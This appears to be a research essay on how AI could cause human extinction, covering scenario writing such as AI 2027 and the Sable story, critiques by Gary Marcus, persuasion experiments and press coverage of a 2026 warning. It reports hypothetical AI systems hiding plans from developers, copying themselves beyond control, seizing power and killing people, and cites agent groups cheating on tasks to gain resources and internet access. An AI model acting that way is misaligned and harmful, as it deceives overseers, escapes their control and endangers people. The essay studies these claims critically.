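Andrew Critch, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman do include that possibility in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They wrote the paper to answer the question "But how?", which they kept hearing in policy debates. They use "omnicide" to mean the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort cases into five categories by who, if anyone, intended to kill. Each category comes with a short story.

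| Who intends to kill | What happens | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots win legal rights and political office, then take over almost all work, and solar panels replace farmland | Most of the remaining people starve |
| A state | Governments give drone fleets automatic rules for retaliation, and small border incidents escalate | A world war kills almost everyone |
| An institution | A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease and fails to bargain with its vaccine | Most people die within months |
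| Individuals | Extremists rehearse an attack in a simulated world until it works | Most or all people die |
| An AI | An AI takes power with human allies, then builds an economy that does not need people | It uses living things, including people, as raw material |

Most of the detail in these stories is political. Critch and Tsimerman explain at some length why employees might become more loyal to a robotics company than to their country, but cover the extremists' attack in a single sentence. Only the last story clearly ends with everyone dead. The others fit the definition of omnicide but could leave survivors, and RAND's team would ask what happened to those survivors.

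The classification is easier to defend than the scenarios because it covers every possible case. Either somebody intended to kill or nobody did, and any intention must belong to a state, another institution, an individual or an AI. A case that fits two categories goes in whichever comes first on the list. Covering every case doesn't show that any of the five categories is likely.

Critch and Tsimerman also give a social reason for telling such stories. They argue that raising a scenario can feel strange even if everybody privately finds it plausible, and that prevention requires people to know that others take it seriously too. Rethink Priorities similarly guesses that some people leave AI off their lists for fear of looking silly.

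### AI 2027 and its timetable

AI 2027 is much more detailed. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published it in April 2025, and it describes, with dates, a race to build more powerful AI. During 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, and the story then splits into two endings. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned AI could turn against people as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If people align the AI, power passes to a few dozen technology magnates and American officials.

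The misaligned ending directly addresses RAND's condition that the AI must be able to survive without humans. It describes the killing in only a few lines, which Steven Pinker found impossible to believe. Most of the work went into the years before the killing.

People can check the predictions for those years. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had forecast were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, the rise to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same calculation would change those dates to August 2027 and the end of 2028.

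The writers graded their own work, and forecasts made in April 2025 about the rest of that year are not a severe test. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* rates each prediction on a scale that includes "Behind" and "Not Yet Testable", and publishes the evidence on both sides. It uses the writers' grades as one of its reference points, so the two assessments are not entirely separate.

Their forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Before publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the rapid rise in AI's abilities had moved from 2027 to 2028, but the team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year. Early in 2026 he expected an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers, in late 2029. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought this forward to mid-2028 after unexpectedly fast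 progress in coding. An update in August changed little.

The largest revision came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that in 2027 an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, unless somebody deliberately slows development. The five-month figure is uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before.

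This record makes it harder to dismiss AI 2027 for its timetable. It gives much less support to its ending, because how fast AI learns to do research is little evidence of whether an AI would want to kill people or could reach the last survivors.

### The story in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a general argument in their 2025 book and illustrate it with a story. In the story, an AI called Sable hides its plans from the company that trained it, copies itself beyond the company's reach, and gathers money and human helpers. It then releases an engineered disease. People need AI to find treatments and replace lost workers, so they hand it more and more of the economy. Once its machines no longer depend on people, its industry makes the planet uninhabitable.

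Sable thus acquires most of what RAND's team thought an AI would need, although its aim is not extinction as such. The story is vaguest about the advanced technology that frees Sable from human labour. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer the story as a forecast, since they think people cannot foresee a superintelligence's moves. A flaw in it therefore doesn't refute the book, but it also gives the book's case little support.

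The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for openly in their book: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this is doomed. The review also finds two premises that the book relies on but barely defends. According to Lawfare, the thesis remains unproven because Yudkowsky and Soares cannot settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

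Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition assumes what they need to prove. An economist can understand a market without directing it. Steering also requires memory, feedback, lasting goals and some means of acting.

That distinction is sound, but developers have been adding the missing parts. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post for the book's first anniversary, lists incidents from that summer in which groups of AI agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. Those agents were steering as well as predicting, but they were far from overthrowing anyone, so Lawfare's question about whether an AI would succeed is still open.

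Even sympathetic readers disagreed about how much the details matter. A *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong accepts the claim in the book's title, but adds "probably" before "dies". Asterisk's *More Was Possible* notes that prominent bloggers recommended the book to the public despite such reservations, because anything that draws attention to the risk seemed useful. The review disagrees with them, insisting that "Details matter".

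### Losing influence without an attack

Some accounts involve neither an AI like Sable nor an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that people could slowly lose control of the economy, politics and culture as AI takes over the work that keeps them going. One of those colleagues, David Krueger, had proposed that the 2023 statement be a single sentence.

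The mechanism is easiest to see in the economy, and it does not require any AI to escape or plan a murder. Employers and governments have to take some account of people's interests because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines do those jobs better, a government loses less by neglecting its citizens. A company that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that does not, so even managers who dislike the trend have a reason to follow it.

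This scenario avoids many of the usual objections because it has no moment when somebody should have shut the AI down, and no weapon whose effects RAND could calculate. The first story in Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy is a version of it with dates, in which robots enter the workforce as legal persons in 2030, people become a minority of both consumers and voters, and farming becomes less profitable than other uses of the land.

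It is much less clear how losing influence would lead to death. Feeding people might cost a rich machine economy very little, and people who had lost power could still live in comfort for a long time. Slow change also gives them more chances to notice and vote for something else while their votes still count. Defenders of the argument can answer that whoever acted first would lose out to competitors, but they then have to show that governments could not agree on common rules. As it stands, the argument explains a permanent loss of control better than it explains everyone's death.

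A co-author of the work, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, does think AI could cause extinction, either quickly, as in AI 2027, or gradually. He thinks such an outcome may be more likely than not.

### Gary Marcus and the missing step

All these accounts describe how AI gains power in more detail than how the last person dies. Gary Marcus attacked this gap in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's warning about the next five years. Marcus says AI is already doing harm, and he praises the Yudkowsky and Soares book as entertaining science fiction and as a call to take the risks seriously, but its account of the extinction did not convince him.

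His main complaint is that he has never seen anyone in Coxon's camp explain "with nuance and sophistication" how a motive and superintelligence would lead to everyone's death. He thinks they constantly underestimate humanity. He also says they know almost nothing about war, although they are in effect imagining one between people and machines. In his view, working at OpenAI or Anthropic qualifies someone to describe what colleagues there believe, but doesn't make them an expert on how the rest of the world works.

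In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall agrees that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields it would come from. He compares their percentage estimates to the pitches of start-up founders, who promise fantastic profits because an investor needs only one of them to be right. But he cautions critics on the left against dismissing the warnings as a scare tactic.

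RAND's study partly answers the complaint about expertise. Its team, based at an institute that specialises in national security, looked for the step that Marcus finds missing and could not rule it out for two of the three threats. But the team also found formidable obstacles, so the study gives Marcus no reason to expect extinction by 2030.

The best reply to Marcus is that an AI would not have to kill everyone to win. The Existential Risk Observatory made this argument against RAND, pointing out that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's nine million people. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. In the discussion below the post, it adds that past genocides needed little technology once the killers ruled the population, and that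 an AI in permanent control would be in no hurry.

This is a good answer to RAND's calculations about survivors. A community that hides from an epidemic is safe only if nobody comes looking for it later, and if people have permanently lost control, AI systems could search for survivors at any time.

However, the Dutch surrendered to an army that had invaded their country, and the Germans wanted most of them alive and working. An AI would need robots or human collaborators to occupy a country, and a reason to kill people it had already defeated. The reply therefore replaces the question of how an AI would kill people with the question of how it would conquer them, which it leaves unanswered. Commenters under the post noticed this, and one wrote that the post "could have done with a concrete example".

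The reply also gives up the claim that provoked Marcus, because an AI with unlimited time does not have to cause extinction by 2030. The argument therefore supports eventual extinction much better than extinction within five years. It is most convincing as an argument about existential catastrophe in the broader sense.

Marcus's point about war is weaker against scenarios that don't involve one. Military history is of little help in judging whether people could starve because machines had taken the farmland, and a critic would learn more from an economist.

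### Too vague, too specific or too dangerous

A writer who wants to satisfy Marcus can be criticized at any level of detail. Readers can fairly say that a vague story, like the extremists' attack in the taxonomy, skips the hard part, while critics of a specific story can pick out its least believable detail. Refuting that detail refutes only one story, but readers who can't check the technical parts have good reason to judge a writer by the parts they can check, so one silly detail may discredit the whole argument.

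Dates make this worse, but they also let people check a scenario, which they can't do with a vague claim that AI will one day be dangerous. Because AI 2027 gave numbers, its writers and everyone else could find out that it had been too fast in some respects.

If the scenario were complete enough to persuade an epidemiologist, it might also help someone start an epidemic. Philosophers call true information that could enable harm an "information hazard". The hazard is greatest for the step doubters most want to see, which is how an AI would kill people who are trying to hide. A writer can describe an AI company's internal politics freely, but should not publish a convincing account of that step.

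Responsible writers will therefore leave that step out even if they could supply it, which makes the lack of a convincing public scenario somewhat weaker evidence against the danger. But this reasoning is easy to abuse, because anybody can claim to have a scenario that is too dangerous to share, and the public has no way to check whether it exists.

RAND's approach is a reasonable compromise. Its team published the obstacles, the capabilities needed to overcome them and a verdict on each threat, without laying out a plan. Governments could also have specialists review the sensitive parts in private, then publish how far they agreed. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, but governments could choose people with no stake in AI companies.

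Much of the detail doubters ask for is safe to discuss. For example, whether an AI could survive a collapse depends partly on how soon robots could run mines and power stations without people, and engineers can debate that openly.

### Belief, planning and places to intervene

These scenarios are fairly weak reasons to expect extinction from AI. They show at most that certain routes are possible, and each leaves some essential step to the reader's judgement. RAND's study is the most useful for this purpose, because its sceptical team tried to work out how AI could cause extinction and reported both what they could not rule out and the obstacles they found.

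Planners can use a scenario without believing it. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a series of RAND exercises that used an imagined crisis to prepare the American government for advanced AI. The exercises led to proposals for better monitoring of how AI capabilities spread, earlier warning of outbreaks and stronger intelligence work. Those may be good ideas even if the crisis never happens. A planning scenario needs to make participants face realistic decisions, and AI 2027 could be useful for that even though Pinker doesn't believe its ending.

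Engineers and lawmakers need to know where they could interrupt a path to extinction. RAND's four conditions are well suited to this, because an AI would have to meet all four to cause extinction. A government that could not tell whether an AI had dangerous aims might still keep it away from critical physical systems, or make sure it could not run for long without human maintenance.

Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy shows the limits of such a defence, because humanity has to avoid all five kinds of omnicide and some of them can happen without meeting RAND's conditions. If extremists or a government intend to kill everyone, the AI they use doesn't need to have that aim itself. If nobody intends to kill, there may be no deception to detect. Critch and Tsimerman conclude that each kind calls for different preventive measures, but they offer no solutions because they think most of them depend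 on political choices about security and liberty.

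## Experiments that tried to change people's minds

On average, people become slightly more worried about AI after they read or hear an argument that it could kill everyone. Three studies asked for a probability before and after, and the average rose by about one to seven percentage points. Most of these experiments are small, and several had no comparison group. Their materials ranged from a paragraph on a screen to an hour with an author, so it is hard to tell whether answering the question "how, exactly?" would persuade someone who asks it.

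### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four quick polls of about 570 people, 500 of them in the main one. AI Impacts recruited Americans through Positly, a website that finds participants for studies. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the chance again.

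One of the eleven arguments was a control. It was introduced, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about how AI might contribute a great deal to music. Changes in the answers of people who read it help show how much answers change without a relevant argument.

In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The ten real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. Even this small effect is uncertain, because if each change had been equally likely to go up or down, a gap as large as 20% against 15% would still appear about 6% of the time. Participants rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising estimates, ahead of two of the real arguments.

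The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as catastrophic new tools or change that comes too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next, including one that AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lays out much like the usual four-step argument. This order fits Quinnipiac's finding that Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about autonomous AI. But only about 45 people read each argument, so a few different answers could have changed the order.

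The appeal to expert opinion did worst of all, although campaigners use it constantly. Participants read that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. Before reading this, they had given a median estimate of 11% and an average of 24%, so the experts' figure was lower than at least half of the participants' own estimates. One reader of the results suggested that these people lowered their estimates toward the experts' number, which would be a sensible response. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the number may not be the only problem. A commenter in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* noticed that expert opinion was also the least compelling argument in a poll of the forum's readers.

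Counterarguments had a larger effect than the arguments. In the first poll, which listed objections under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. Many of those who lowered their estimates still called the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the objections in later polls, estimates rose overall. This fits support theory, which predicts lower estimates when a text gives people reasons to expect survival. But these were separate small polls, and nobody randomly assigned people to see the objections.

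The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. Some typed a number into a text box, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers most, in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People who clicked buttons gave much lower estimates from the start. Two of the buttons were for "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made small numbers seem more acceptable. If a study used a slider for the first estimate and buttons for the second, an argument could therefore appear to reassure people even if it had no effect.

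### News items and a talk at Harvard

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory found a larger change with news articles and videos (*Paper Summary*, 2023). In ten surveys of 50 people each, American and Dutch participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched an item about the danger, and answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did. Depending on the item, 26% to 64% of people added AI to their list of likely causes of extinction or moved it higher. This measure counted any move downward as "no effect", so random changes in people's answers could only make the items look more effective.

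Kestin and Soares studied a longer attempt at persuasion. On March 11, 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded.

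People chose from seven ranges. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, which overstates the change, because the middle answer moved up by just one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%.

| How much people had heard about the subject before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in percentage points |
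|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views changed most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

These results do not show how the talk would affect the public. People chose to attend an evening event about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and 93% of those surveyed already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They may have been unusually willing to accept the argument, or their estimates may have had less room to rise because they were already high. About half of those present did not complete both surveys, including anyone who left early out of annoyance.

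The Harvard study also had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of other parts of the event. People may have reconsidered their first answer simply because they were asked again. The organisers could have tested for this by randomly inviting half of the applicants to a second date and surveying them twice before they heard the talk. If that half's estimates had also risen by six points, the talk would not explain the rise. Georgiadis's study has the same weakness.

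After an hour with a speaker who plainly wants them to worry, people may give a higher number to please him, and a control group that only waits would not correct for this. The survey was anonymous, which helps, but Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. A better check would be for an unconnected organisation to ask the same people some weeks later.

### Essays with a placebo

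In an older and larger experiment in 2016, Scott Alexander asked about 3,000 readers of his blog to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their date of birth. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth was a placebo about whether we live in a simulation. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reports that concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. Readers of the AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

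The four AI essays did about equally well. They emphasised different parts of the argument, but Alexander found little sign that each was most convincing on the step it explained best. Readers may have become more worried in general and then raised their ratings for every step, though the data were too noisy to be sure. If so, a long explanation of one step could make the other steps seem more likely without giving any reason to believe them.

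The participants were regular readers of a blog that had often discussed AI risk, and only about 2% had never heard of the debate. Alexander had written one of the essays. By one commenter's count, more than a third of the participants did not return for the follow-up. Still, this is the best available evidence that a text about AI risk can have an effect that lasts more than a day.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 815 Americans, 97 of whom read a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards, these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if views had changed as if they had not. Readers also had less confidence in safety testing, but the questions about testing were different before and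 after, which could explain part of the drop. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about people losing control of AI had changed. The researchers did not ask about extinction.

The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions described the systems as if they were people, with phrases about how they "think", and others did not. This wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style.

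### Convincing people and mobilising them

All of these studies measured beliefs or worry. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) investigated which messages would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans evaluated 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the strongest and the weakest.

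Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, extinction did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test doesn't show that people found the extinction messages implausible, because a message can convince people without mobilising them. In The Argument's poll, nearly all the voters who thought extinction from AI was likely left AI out of their top two issues. Someone in that group could fully believe the message about extinction and still choose the one about jobs. Conversely, a parent might sign a petition about chatbots and children while giving extinction a probability of zero.

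It doesn't show that those messages would fail to mobilise anyone, either. The method ranks messages against each other, so a message could come last even if many people would act on it. Participants only predicted what would move them, and the study didn't count actual signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues give a reason for caution about the winning theme. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the risk to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. With only three messages per theme, one weak sentence can also change a theme's result. A single message about an AI therapist pulled the mental health theme well below where the other two would have put it.

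Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction did poorly partly because people want to avoid reminders of death, though they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. In their focus groups, participants who discussed children kept returning to the suicides of two teenagers, which suggests that death does not always make people turn away. The researchers also suggest that people engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and this explanation fits those conversations better.

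The title's advice to become more "concrete" means talking about familiar harms, such as losing a job. This could easily mislead someone who is deciding whether to write a scenario, because people who ask how AI would kill everyone want to know the steps that lead from AI to extinction. A message can be familiar without describing any route to extinction, like "AI could take your job", or detailed but remote from most people's lives, like a careful account of how an AI might deceive the operators of a missile-warning system. The message test favours familiar harms and provides no evidence about detailed pathways.

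### Machine learning researchers

Specialists seem to want evidence more than stories. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave about 28 machine learning researchers eight readings and talks on AI safety. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The favourite was a series of posts by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, and Joseph Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI came last. They preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. Several asked for empirical evidence instead of what they considered speculation.

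The study dates from 2022, and researchers might react differently now that later systems have provided much more evidence of AI misbehaving. It was a pilot, everyone received the material in the same order, and a talk by Gates, one of the organisers, came second. Most importantly, Gates and Burns did not measure whether the material changed the researchers' estimates of the risk. One commenter pointed out that the two least popular items were perhaps the most direct about existential risk, so specialists may approve of a text because it asks them to accept less.

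Field ran a newer test as part of the survey of 111 experts published in 2025, and randomly assigned each expert one of four readings. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, chosen because it presents a vivid scenario set in the near future. The others were Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, an older warning about technology in general, and a magazine article that did not mention extinction.

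The experts' views shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and no reading did significantly better than another. They found Russell's text the most convincing. One participant complained that a reading offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people continued past the readings, or about 22 per reading if the groups were equal, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. A short excerpt was also unlikely to change minds when months of argument in the persuasion tournament had not.

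### Stories and chatbots

The pilot study in Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* comes closest to comparing a story with a general argument. Its 100 participants, 20 of them Wilson's friends and relatives, each read one of four texts. The first described experts' concerns, the second explained why an AI might seek power, and the third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire somebody to run a huge company. The fourth told a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Participants then rated how much the text had changed their concern, from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned).

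The story scored highest, with an average of 1.88, while the others scored between 1.24 and 1.52. With only 25 readers per text, differences this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The story also differed from the other texts in several ways. People spent over four minutes on it, compared with about a minute and a half on the experts' views, and it began with real incidents, such as a Microsoft chatbot that threatened a philosophy professor. It ends with AI systems running companies and countries, but nobody dies, so even a clearly higher score would have been evidence about views on loss of control, not extinction.

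In this study, 80% of those who read about experts' concerns said they had become more worried, although the text cited the same 5% figure that may have lowered estimates in the AI Impacts poll. The two results are compatible because Wilson did not first ask participants for a probability, so they had no number of their own to compare with the experts'. People who have just read a warning may also say it worried them because that seems the natural answer, so asking them directly whether they became more worried is a poor measure of persuasion.

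Unlike an essay, a chatbot can respond to each person's doubts. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* presents one designed to argue that AI would kill everyone. Its makers ask users to rate how much it changed their minds, and the post reports some encouraging answers. But only some users leave a rating, there is no comparison group, and people who already agreed have given both high and low scores. One reader found that the chatbot had invented a statistic and a quotation from a real paper. Another asked whether the same method could persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. The makers replied that the method depends on valid arguments, but they keep their instructions private in case someone adapts them to argue for something false.

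None of these experiments tested a feature film or a novel. Trippenbach and colleagues say that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion. They think it could do so because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. Viewers of a film about extinction from AI would have no such memories.

### How to test the effect of detail

No study described here varied only the amount of detail in a pathway to extinction. AI Impacts, Alexander and Field gave people texts about different dangers or by different writers, and the headline experiments reported by Neuroscience News compared different kinds of risk. Hou and colleagues used the right method, but to study human-like language. They edited the same articles into two versions that differed only in that language, so they could attribute any difference in results to it.

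Researchers could test the effect of detail directly in the same way, by describing one route to extinction at several levels of detail and randomly assigning each participant to one version.

| Text | What it adds | What it would mean if estimates were higher than for the text above |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral article about AI | Nothing about extinction | (Starting point) |
| Bare claim | AI could kill every human being | Merely hearing the claim makes it seem likelier |
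| General mechanism | Why an AI might do so | People respond to a reason |
| Pathway | The steps from AI to the last death | People respond to seeing how it could happen |
| Scenario | Names, dates and places | People respond to vividness |

A higher estimate for the scenario than for the pathway would suggest a conjunction error, because names and dates make the story more specific without giving any further reason to expect extinction. A higher estimate for the pathway than for the mechanism is harder to interpret. Readers might have discovered a route they had overlooked, or they might just have been swayed by the story.

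All five texts would need the same length, tone and supposed author, with neutral material about the history of computing to fill out the shorter ones. None should state a probability, in case readers move their own estimates toward it. The four about extinction should make clear that nobody survives. The researchers would also need several routes to extinction, such as an engineered disease, a nuclear war and a gradual loss of farmland, because a single one might be unusually believable or silly. They could leave out dangerous technical information and still describe the steps and the obstacles, as RAND's team did.

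Participants would type two probabilities into a text box. The first is the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 in any way, and the second is the probability that it will do so by the route they read about or, for the first two groups, by a route named in the question. The second should not be higher than the first, so the answers would show who had made the mistake of rating one route as more likely than all routes combined. To test whether people were moved to act and not only convinced, the researchers could also ask how AI ranks among other problems and offer a real choice, such as donating part of their payment for taking part. They could repeat the questions a month later.

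The experiment would have to be much larger than most earlier ones. People's estimates could plausibly have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points when many answer 1% and a few answer 90%. In that case, the researchers would need about 1,100 people per text, or 5,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two texts at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a difference of 1.3 points, the average change in the AI Impacts poll, they would need about 5,800 per text. Asking people for an estimate before they read the text would reduce these numbers, and Alexander found no sign that this distorted their later answers.

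A second version could use conversations, following the design of *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied how talking with an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories. Participants in that study described a theory they found credible and explained why, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and had three rounds of chat with GPT-4, whose instructions differed between randomly assigned groups. In a study of extinction, people would first explain their doubts. One chatbot would answer with general mechanisms only, and another would add the steps of a pathway to extinction. The researchers would have to check the transcripts for invented facts.

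The most informative participants would be those who say at the start that they doubt AI could cause extinction because nobody has explained how it would happen. If an explanation they find clear and believable raises their estimates no more than the bare claim does, the lack of one was probably not their main reason for doubt.

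## How the media present extinction claims

Most people encounter the claim that AI could kill everyone in news stories and on social media, not in research experiments. Journalists decide which warnings to cover, whom to quote and how much to explain. In September 2026 they had only hours to make these decisions after a little-known researcher announced his resignation in a post that drew more than 100 million views.

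### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on September 8 after about three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then, for roughly the last four months, at Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026).

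Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, also supported the warning, but more cautiously. He expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without better alignment, and wrote that in that case "most people could die", which stops short of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable". He has also told CNN that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess", and Axios quoted that remark alongside Hinton's own estimate of 10% to 20%.

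American politicians of both parties responded within two days. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Democratic senator Chris Murphy on the companies' "blind race to build a death machine first". Republican senator Ted Cruz, who strongly favours beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening".

Others dismissed the warning just as quickly. A Pentagon official called it a "doom loop". *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked President Trump about extinction on September 10, he said he had no concerns. He was worried about losing to China, and thought the United States was about a year ahead. Three days later he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). The next day he called the fear a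 hoax, comparing it to the Russia investigation and climate change. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also phoned in to a conference of technology executives and told them "the robots will not be taking over".

### What reporters asked, and what they explained

Journalists noticed that the warning didn't explain how AI would cause extinction. Axios asked how, "exactly", AI would kill us all. Brown (2026) took up the same question for Scripps News nine days after the resignation, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. ABC News carried an Associated Press article, *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), that went through the best-known scenarios one by one. Forlini's Fortune article, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026), asked what people were supposed to do about the threat.

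| Source | Detail about how AI would kill people | Where the explanation stops |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | People turn AI into a weapon, or AI escapes control and helps to make weapons, cripples infrastructure or centralises power | Civilisation collapses |
| ABC News, on nuclear war | AI gets countries to fire missiles at each other, and a nuclear winter follows | Devastation of life on Earth |
| ABC News, on disease | Someone makes a new pathogen in a laboratory and releases it in several places | Infection of large populations |
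| Forlini | None, because she wanted evidence about the companies | Does not apply |

Axios gave general mechanisms and the Associated Press came closer to pathways, in terms of the levels of detail set out at the beginning. The Associated Press also reported doubts about these pathways. RAND researchers had concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have safeguards, though this could change if militaries built AI into their decisions. In the researchers' disease scenario, people, not an autonomous AI, oversee the attack.

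In the article's real example, Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with research that might make the chikungunya virus more harmful. This shows that people make such requests, but one request about a mosquito-borne virus is very far from a disease that kills everybody. None of the routes in the table covers how the last survivors would die, which Gary Marcus was asking about the same month.

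Coxon accepted part of the criticism, writing that he needed to "work on" explaining how AI would end humanity and that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, suggests an explanation based on the philosopher Günther Anders, who argued after Hiroshima that people had become able to produce far more than they could imagine. Anders called this difference the "Promethean gap". A photographer can show a destroyed city but not the extinction of humanity. There are familiar images of nuclear war and pandemics, such as mushroom clouds and hospitals, but none of losing control of a superintelligence.

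This may be why reporters so often explain warnings about superintelligence with stories about bombs and viruses. A reporter with a few hundred words can rely on what readers already know about those. But these stories change the claim, because readers may think mainly of terrorists with a new tool, when Coxon was warning about systems that improve themselves.

The Week's *How could AI cause human extinction?* complained that an earlier warning was vague about how the apocalypse would happen. It then gave what is still the standard answer, quoting Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who suggested that malicious people might use AI to design biological weapons or deliberately release an AI that attacks humans.

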